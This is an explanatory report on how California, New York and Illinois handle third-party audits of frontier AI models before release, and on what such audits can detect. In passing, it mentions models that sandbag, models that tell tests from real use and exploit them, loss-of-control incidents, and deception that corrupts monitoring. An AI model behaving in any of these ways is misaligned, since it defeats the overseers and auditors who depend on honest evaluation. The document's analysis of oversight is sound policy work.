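# Should States Require Audits of Frontier AI Models Before Release to Prevent Mass-Casualty Disasters?

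## Frontier models, mass-casualty risk and three kinds of audit

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. It can write software, answer expert questions in chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies make such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Much of what makes a model useful to a biologist or a security engineer could also help someone kill many people, and since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about that danger. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make the largest developers hire outside auditors.

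### Who the laws cover

Legislators defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California law, contains the definition that the other two states adopted almost unchanged. It defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" (one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A computer doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so a company can exceed the threshold by training an older model further.

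The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In practice, that means a handful of companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is crude, since a model's danger depends on what it can do and developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define the frontier by ability, counting any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's legislators partly acknowledged the weakness of a computing threshold in SB 53, where they wrote that smaller companies, or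 models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. A new California bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*.

### What counts as a catastrophe

All three states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. And the model must have done one of these things:

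- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended law that brought the threshold into line with California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the change in detail. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets it at "more than fifty people". Some later summaries, including the one by Levi and colleagues, still give the old number.

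The definition is narrower than it first looks. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law would not cover a model that gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people, even though that advice could kill far more than 50 of them. The definition also excludes information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model. An examiner applying the weapons clause therefore has to work out what the model adds to those sources, which is harder than checking whether it can produce alarming information. On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause covers a model that attacks a hospital network on its own, but not one that does so under a hacker's close supervision.

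Other words pull the opposite way. "Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only cause, or even the main one. "Storage" and "use" reach a model that thieves steal from a company's servers and a model that the company runs only for its own staff. Nor does anyone have to be hurt: a billion dollars in wrecked property is enough. (In New York, a fall in the value of shares does not count toward the billion.)

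The best evidence on the weapons risk is worrying but inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out falls well short of showing that a novice could succeed.

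Loss-of-control incidents have already happened, though at a scale far below 50 deaths. The sponsor's page for AB 1, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), mentions several in the summer of 2026, including an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the page, it is unclear whether any of them was serious enough for SB 53 to require the company to report it.

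### Evaluations, audits, certificates and safety cases

Some of the disagreement about checking AI models arises because people use a few terms loosely. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as giving it a set of virology problems and scoring its answers.

An audit is broader than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use the word for a methodical review, by someone qualified, of an organization's activities, records, technology and claims. The auditor then vouches that the claims are true or that the organization meets a standard. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also rely entirely on records and staff interviews, without ever prompting the model.

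Certification is a formal declaration by an authorized body that a product or organization meets a stated standard. Aviation regulators, for example, certify new aircraft designs. The standard has to exist first, because without one an inspector can only offer an opinion.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence at each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer usually drafts it, which gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and that if it could, filters would catch the request.

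### Did they follow the plan, is the plan good, is the model safe?

Each of the three state laws centers on a frontier AI framework, the developer's published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The plan has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become worrying and the security of unreleased models. Legislators left the substance to the companies. For example, a developer must describe how it sets its danger thresholds, but the law doesn't specify what they should be.

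An audit could therefore take any of three forms. A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its framework and the law. An adequacy review judges whether following the framework would reduce the risk enough. A model safety finding is a conclusion that a particular model will not materially contribute to a catastrophe.

An invented company, Dunmore AI, has a framework with a single rule about weapons, "test for weapons knowledge before release." Dunmore's staff give its new model 200 multiple-choice questions about pathogens and nerve agents, file the score and release the model the same afternoon. A compliance auditor later finds the test log, sees that the test came before the launch, and reports that Dunmore followed its rule. The report is correct but close to useless as a guide to danger. The rule sets no score at which Dunmore has to stop, and a multiple-choice test cannot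 show whether the model could coach a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. An adequacy reviewer would have rejected the plan for these reasons.

Suppose Dunmore accepts the criticism and writes a new plan. Under this plan, biologists spend six weeks trying to get dangerous help out of each model. Untrained volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks in a laboratory, some with the model's help and some without. If the model helps them by more than a stated amount, Dunmore withholds it. Filters screen users' requests. The reviewer approves the plan, and Dunmore carries it out in full.

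The model may still be dangerous even though everyone followed a good plan. The biologists may not have found the phrasing that would elicit dangerous information, or a user may find a way around the filters in the second month after release.

Dunmore could also fail its compliance audit even though its product is harmless, if it skipped its tests entirely and released a model too weak to help anyone build anything. So the public learns very little from a headline that Dunmore "passed its audit" unless they also know which of these things the auditor looked at.

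The questions also need different evidence. Auditors can check compliance mostly from records, and two competent auditors should usually agree. Judging adequacy requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, a partly political judgment that the legislature, a regulator or the auditor has to make. Judging whether a model is safe requires predicting how a new kind of system will behave when millions of people use it, some of whom will try to misuse it.

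### What the proposals would require

The most demanding proposal would bar a developer from releasing a frontier model until an outside auditor finds that the model will not help cause a catastrophe. None of the three state laws requires this. New York's original act included parts of the proposal. According to Cooley, the act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it separately required an annual compliance audit. The auditor had no veto, however, because the audit was not a condition of each release. The March 2026 amendments removed both the prohibition and the audit requirement.

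A less strict option than the veto is a legal duty to have an adequate plan. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for this duty and cites the version of New York's bill before its amendment as a good example, because it required "reasonable" safety protocols and safeguards. Dunmore can defend itself by producing the test log if the law demands only that it follow its plan, but if the plan must also be reasonable, a court can find the 200-question quiz inadequate.

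The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly compliance audit, starting in 2028, in which an outside auditor reports on whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law. AB 1 would instead place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. California and New York have the weakest requirement, which is disclosure alone. A large frontier developer must publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

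### The two opening positions

Supporters of a mandate start from a conflict of interest. The company that decides whether its model is safe to release loses money and ground to competitors if the answer is no. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They argue that publishing more information cannot fix this, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret, and they object to companies "checking their own homework". They also have some evidence that outside testing helps. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that test AI models or other products, so they have a stake in the solution they propose,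 though that doesn't make their account of the problem wrong. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan makes a political argument, that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from information companies volunteered.

Opponents of a strong mandate, and quite a few people who like the idea in principle, answer that nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. They also warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work. Another worry is that there are too few auditors. When a California State Assembly committee added yearly compliance audits to a draft of SB 53 in July 2025, it delayed their start until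 2030 to give a "nascent industry" time to grow. Even Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two of the four confidence levels on their own audit scale are not yet feasible. They also warn of an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job the auditor actually had. A clean report on Dunmore's paperwork could make people trust the model more without giving them any better reason to. The difficulty of certifying safety counts most against the veto, because an auditor can check whether Dunmore ran its tests without knowing how to prove that any model is safe.

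## What state audit clauses have required, from California's SB 1047 to Illinois

Between 2024 and 2026, legislatures in California, New York and Illinois passed four bills on frontier models that had required yearly outside audits in at least one draft. California's governor vetoed the first bill, and legislators in California and New York cut the audits from the next two before passing them. Only the Illinois audit became law. The four audit clauses look much alike, but compliance auditors can check only the duties a law contains, and those duties differed a great deal between the bills.

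### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, from 2024, was the most demanding of the four bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists its most criticized provisions, which would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year, build in a way to shut a model down completely (the "kill switch") and put safety protocols in place before training began. Fines would have depended on the cost of the computing power, up to 10% of it for a first violation, or $10 million for a developer that had spent $100 million.

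The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would have decided before each launch whether the risk was unreasonable, without needing approval from the auditor, who would have come once a year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Newsom was concerned that the shutdown, testing and audit requirements would "stymie innovation" at the state's leading AI companies. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* also attributes the veto to fears for California's competitiveness. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, and that it might give the public a false sense of security while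 smaller, specialized models caused harm.

None of this was aimed at audits in particular, so the veto is weak evidence that Newsom objected to them. The expert group he then asked for advice recommended third-party audits in its final report, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

### Two audits that legislators cut in 2025

California's next bill, SB 53, cleared an Assembly committee 9–0 in July 2025, after the committee added compliance audits that were to begin in 2030. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee and now sponsors AB 1, acknowledged the limits of such audits. In Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), she said the basis of the bill was that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them. No outside party would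 have judged whether the protocols themselves were good.

Even this modest audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. The bill was last amended on Friday, September 5, according to its history on FastDemocracy, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the changes made that day removed the audit requirement. A California State Assembly committee analysis dated September 11 says legislators narrowed the bill to "address opposition concerns" and lists the audit first among the cuts. Newsom signed the amended bill on September 29.

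New York's audit would have been more thorough, but legislators cut it too. PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, which tracks the bill, dates one amended version to June 3, 2025, and the next to June 9. The New York State Senate's June 3 text requires a yearly audit, but its June 9 text, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does not. Both chambers passed the June 9 version on June 12. That month, MultiState attributed the removal to concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits.

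Cooley's comparison of the New York and California laws and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) both wrongly treat the audit as part of the act that New York first adopted. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, banned releasing a model at unreasonable risk but did not require an audit. The amendments of March 2026 removed only the ban, because the audit requirement had been dropped nine months earlier.

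Illinois later adopted much of the wording of New York's June 3 clause. Both texts require a third party to perform a yearly "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section", examine the company's internal controls and have the lead auditor sign the result. But New York's section required much more of companies. It prohibited a release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required "appropriate safeguards". It also defined the safety plan as one with reasonable protections that would, if carried out, "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm".

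An auditor working under that section would have had to look beyond the test log. Dunmore AI, the invented company with the 200-question weapons quiz, would have had to persuade the auditor that the quiz was a reasonable protection and that the launch had not been an unreasonable risk. The New York audit was therefore nominally a compliance audit, but it would also have required an adequacy review and some judgment about the model's safety.

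The June 3 draft would also have helped auditors by requiring a developer to write its plan in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. By June 9 legislators had replaced this with a much vaguer line about enabling the developer or a third party to comply with the law. Illinois has no such requirement, so its auditors depend on how precisely each company writes its plan.

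### What the Illinois auditor has to check

The Illinois audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold. A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with "the requirements of this Section", starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Smaller frontier developers must still publish some basic facts about each new model.

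Law firms disagree about what those words cover. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's obligations under the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reads the audit as covering only the section on frontier AI frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds close to testing the model.

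DLA Piper's narrower reading of the audit clause is right. The clause sits in Section 10 of the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, and the drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole law. They did so even within the clause, which entitles the auditor to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under "this Act". The best evidence for the wider reading is in Section 17, which lets developers comply through a federal scheme instead, but only if that scheme has equivalent audits of risk assessments and of incident reporting. That may show what some drafters had in mind, but it doesn't add anything to the auditor's job in Section 10.

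Still, Section 10 covers more than the framework. The auditor also has to check whether the developer:

- published a transparency report before or at the release of each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments;
- sent the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

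The audit does not directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Section 15) or the whistleblower protections (Section 20). An auditor could therefore find that a company had substantially complied even though it had retaliated against an employee who went to the attorney general. The audit may still cover incident reporting indirectly, because the developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer must follow that framework.

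As in California, the Act leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The developer judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and the auditor checks that the developer carried out the review it described.

The auditor comes closest to assessing the model itself when checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements. If Dunmore announced that its model gave beginners no help with pathogens while its own tests showed that it did, the auditor would have to treat that as a breach. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake based on a weak test probably wouldn't count as a breach.

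### The auditor and the report

Nobody licenses these auditors, but the Act requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings.

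The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from accounting, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards. The Act does not name an equivalent for frontier models.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor work on its premises and restricting notes and copies. The clause does not mention access to the model. An auditor who wanted to test the model would have to argue that testing was necessary to check compliance. That argument would be easier to make if the developer had promised a specific test result in its framework than if it had promised only that a test would take place.

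The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, a term the Act doesn't define. It must describe and explain any material deviation and recommend any improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. This assessment could be the most useful part of the report because it goes beyond checking documents. An auditor might find, for example, that a safety chief signed every form but had no power to delay a launch. The rest of the report covers the auditor's staff, methods, sources and conflicts of interest.

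### What the state and the public can see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

The developer makes the redactions and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

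The state has no explicit right to see that full copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act grants it "with redactions", the same ones the company may make for the public. New York's June 3 draft would have let state officials see the report with only the redactions that federal law required.

Illinois legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain a full report occasionally, because they exempted any "unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests. A company could hand one over voluntarily, and the attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, the officials who enforce the law will see the same version as the public.

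Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a company's failing to get the audit, publishing a noncompliant document, making a misleading statement or failing to follow its own framework. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The act New York passed in June 2025 had maximum fines ten times as high.

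A bad audit report carries no penalty in itself and doesn't take a model off the market. The Act does prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership and contacts and is filed with a fee.

### A model released in March 2028

Commentators also disagree about when the duties start. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the audit requirement starts in 2028. DLA Piper likewise mentions a delay only for the audit. Levi and colleagues say the framework duty also starts in 2028. The enrolled text supports Levi and colleagues, since the sentence that requires a framework opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028".

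The Act takes effect a year earlier, and so does its requirement for transparency reports. During 2027, a large developer in Illinois must therefore summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should make little difference in practice, because California has required frameworks since January 2026.

Suppose Dunmore has been well above the revenue threshold for years. It publishes its framework on January 1, 2028, and promises six weeks of testing by biologists before each release. On March 15 it launches a new model. What has an outsider checked by then?

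No one outside Dunmore may have checked anything. Dunmore's own staff wrote the framework and transparency report it published, as well as the disclosure statement and any summaries of internal-use risk that were due to the state. The transparency report has to describe the extent of any outside testers' involvement, but Dunmore was free to invite none.

The audit need not have begun when Dunmore releases its model in March 2028. The Act requires Dunmore to retain an auditor "annually" from January 1, 2028, which most naturally means any date that year will do. Even if the Act requires an auditor under contract from the first day, the auditor need not have examined anything by March. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the work. If Dunmore hires its auditor in November and receives the report in February 2029, the public will see a redacted copy by March 2029, about a year after the release.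 And if Dunmore's revenue first passed $500 million in 2027, the audit duty would not apply to it until the end of March 2028, two weeks after the release.

The Illinois audit comes later, but it can still offer protection on release day, mainly as a deterrent. If Dunmore's managers were running late and cut the biologists' six weeks to two, the auditor would find the gap in the records and report it as a material deviation. The attorney general could then sue Dunmore for breaking its own framework. A manager who knows in March that an outsider will read the test log next winter therefore has a reason to keep to the schedule.

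Dunmore could avoid this more easily, however, by changing its framework. The Act lets a developer do so at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Dunmore could shorten the testing period to two weeks on March 1, launch on March 15 and publish the change on March 31. Under the Act's plain wording, an auditor would have no deviation from the framework to report, and critics could challenge the justification only after the model's release.

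The table compares the clauses from all four bills on the three questions. A release ban has its own row because it put a duty on the developer without requiring anyone outside the company to confirm the developer's answer.

| Clause | Did the developer follow its plan and the law? | Is the plan good enough? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, yearly audit (vetoed September 2024) | Yes | No separate finding | No separate finding |
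| California SB 1047, release ban (vetoed September 2024) | No | No | The developer decides before release |
| New York RAISE Act, audit in the June 3, 2025 draft (gone by June 9) | Yes | Yes, because the plan had to be reasonable | In part, because the audit covered the release ban |
| New York RAISE Act, release ban (signed December 2025, removed March 2026) | No | No | The developer decides before release |
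| California SB 53, audit in the July 2025 draft (gone by September 5) | Yes, from 2030 | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315, yearly audit (in law) | Yes, for Section 10, from 2028 | No | No |

### The debate in Illinois

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, SB 315 had been in the Senate since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech", but it passed both chambers within 16 days of its first amendment. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed that amendment, the first of four, on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27.

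The audit was the disputed part of the bill. At a committee hearing on May 13, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", CNHI reported. His objection was fair, and the sponsor responded to it. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed six days later, contains the rules on competence, conflicts of interest and access that are now law, along with the 2028 start date. Curran became a co-sponsor on the day of the House vote.

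Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet objected on May 20, telling the committee that Illinois would still make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certifications. Other industry groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, called the audit premature for similar reasons.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit is "relatively modest" because it checks a company against its own framework. The second point largely answers Linero's objection, because an Illinois auditor never has to decide whether a model is safe, and checking whether Dunmore tested for six weeks takes no national standard. But this holds only when the framework is specific. The center notes that some companies' frameworks contain lines such as "we may also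 solicit external expert input", which no auditor could say a company had broken. The Act gives companies no strong reason to make firmer commitments, and the fines for breaking their own frameworks may discourage them from doing so.

Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of startups called the American Innovators Network, objected that the audit was an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak because a company without a lawyer is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and that smaller companies building on someone else's model could fall under the frontier definition.

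The last worry has some basis. The May 19 amendment included two sentences on who counts as the developer when one company modifies another's model, but the enrolled Act omits them. A startup that adapts a very large open model might therefore have to argue that it is not a frontier developer. If it lost, it would face the basic transparency and incident-reporting duties, but it would not need an audit unless its revenue was above the threshold.

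Kudon also objected that Illinois was breaking an understanding that three states would begin with the same rules, which was true of the audit. But the companies most affected didn't seem to mind. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, and OpenAI presented it as a step toward a national standard.

Supporters mostly cited the size of the danger. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* found only that several companies could not rule out such help. Either claim is a good reason to want some outside check, but doesn't show that a check on compliance would reduce the risk.

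The Illinois audit cannot support the kind of trust that Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, promised at the signing. Didech compared the law to the safeguards that governments built around cars, electricity and air travel, so that people "can trust that these technologies are safe", the Daily Herald reported. Edly-Allen more accurately said that the audits are meant to ensure compliance.

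Illinois kept its audit requirement, while California and New York gave theirs up. Its narrow scope only partly explains this, because California's version was just as narrow, would have started two years later and still fell to opposition. Support from two of the companies that will have to pay for audits probably mattered more. Requests from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency also shaped the amendments. The companies' support could mean that the leading developers accept outside scrutiny, or that they expect this audit to cost them little. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed the bill but worried that such modest standards could "get locked in as the long-term norm".

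## What an auditor examines and how much confidence it gives

Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but AI auditors are still developing theirs. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale that would fill part of the gap. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far a reader should trust an audit's conclusion, given how long the auditors worked and what they could see. An AAL is not a safety rating, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

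### From the engagement to the report

A thorough audit of Dunmore AI, the invented company, would take several months and would probably start with an argument about scope. Dunmore would like the auditor to examine its public chatbot, but the auditor would also ask about its other systems, such as a staff-only research model, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor would also ask who can stop a release and how Dunmore has used its chips. If the chips were busy for three months and the work can't be matched to a known model, Dunmore may have trained one it hasn't mentioned.

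What an auditor can learn depends mostly on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts to the model and reads the answers, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) and the signals that pass through it as it runs, and may also retrain it to see what changes. Gray-box access falls in between and might include a partial view of the internals and samples of the training logs.

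Terms such as "black-box access" are loose. Even the black-box access that Brundage and colleagues have in mind for a basic audit goes well beyond what customers get, because it includes several versions of the model, the chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers) and the ability to turn the filters off. The auditor can then learn what someone could get from Dunmore's model after finding a way around the filters, as well as how the product normally behaves with them on. In December 2025, most outside evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access.

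The auditor next reads the release checklist, the log of concerns staff raised with managers and the record of the launch decision, then asks the people involved what really happened. Dunmore's checklist may have a tick beside "six weeks of biology testing", while one of the biologists may remember testing an older version for the last two weeks. The auditor might never learn that from the files.

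The auditor then reruns a sample of Dunmore's own tests. Matching results suggest that the company did what it reported. If the auditor's danger scores are much higher, Dunmore may have run the tests badly, or run them several times and reported only the lowest score.

Rerunning a poor test only reproduces its unreliable result, so the auditor also needs red-teaming, in which specialists attack the system as a determined criminal would, combining small weaknesses and changing tactics when one fails. How much they find depends heavily on their skill. They also check whether the model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing poorly on a test.

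The auditor does all this work on a copy of the model supplied by Dunmore, and can then check statistically whether customers get the same model. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so asking the same question a thousand times produces a characteristic spread of answers, which serves as a statistical signature. The auditor puts the same questions to the test copy and the public product and compares the spreads. A clear mismatch suggests that Dunmore has changed the model or the system around it.

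Dunmore may refuse some requests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. Dunmore may also correct factual errors in the draft report but has no say over the conclusions. The final report gives the scope, the level of assurance, the reasoning and the assumptions, such as that the systems the auditor sampled are typical of the rest. It also states what would make it out of date; for example, a finding about Dunmore's filters lapses when Dunmore replaces them.

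### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can get every fact right about one model and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they describe four common forms:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooks a riskier one elsewhere in the company.
- Configuration drift: the model stays the same, but the company relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or sends some users to a different model.
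- Unsafe combinations of safe parts: a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may carry it out in harmless-looking pieces when other software chains its steps together.
- Mismatched security: the company guards its public product well and its stored weights badly, so a thief can run the model with no filters at all.

Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but in August 2026 it disclosed that the filters had not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot during those eleven months could have truthfully reported that its filters worked, but would have missed the 133 million contractor conversations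 that ran without them.

For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company. That takes more time and access than judging a model. The four levels differ mainly in how much of the company the auditor can see.

### The four levels

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
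| Access | Black-box access to versions of one system; a few internal documents | Gray-box access to key systems; safety cases, decision records and interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Full access, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Carelessness; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
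| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; intentional concealment | Problems in systems that nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | The auditors can see all major training runs, and computing records show no hidden ones above an agreed size | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
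| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with prompt investment | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

At AAL-1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors largely drop that assumption. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need AAL-4 to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

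They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain.

The scale combines duration, access, methods and the auditor's independence in a single number, which is a weakness because an audit may score well on one and badly on another.

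### The level Illinois buys, and the level a safety finding needs

The Illinois Act doesn't name a level, and its audit doesn't fit neatly into one. It requires less than AAL-1 in that auditors don't have to test the model, as AAL-1 auditors do. But it comes close to AAL-2 in requiring auditors to assess the authority of the company's safety managers, which would be hard to do without decision records and interviews. AAL-2 auditors also check whether the company followed its release procedure. Illinois auditors must check something similar, but they don't have to reproduce any of the company's tests.

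The guaranteed minimum is therefore no better than AAL-1, which is a problem even for a compliance audit, because AAL-1 auditors can't detect a gap between paperwork and practice. At that level, a tidy log of six weeks of biology tests would satisfy the auditor, whether or not the tests took place as described. The Act gives a determined auditor the means to investigate further but does not require it. The fines are also a weak incentive, since a company that skipped its first audit would risk a fine roughly equal to the cost of a proper AAL-2 audit.

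A finding that Dunmore's model is safe, meaning that it will not materially contribute to a mass killing, would need far more. The auditor would have to rule out abilities that only experts can draw out of the model, riskier versions that nobody sampled, and weights stored on a poorly guarded server. AAL-1 auditors can rule out none of these, and AAL-2 auditors only some. AAL-3 is the lowest level at which auditors can examine everything the company does, so a veto over releases could not reasonably rest on anything lower.

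An AAL-3 audit might not be enough. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very skeptical party would not rely on one when the stakes are very high, and a release worth billions of dollars gives a company a strong reason to deceive its auditor. They also list unknown weaknesses in the best current safety techniques among the things such an audit could miss, and no level of access can give an auditor knowledge that nobody has.

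Some findings about a model are easier to reach. An auditor can establish at AAL-1 that a model is dangerous, because one clear demonstration is enough. An auditor may also establish, without seeing everything, that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The best real example of that reasoning comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

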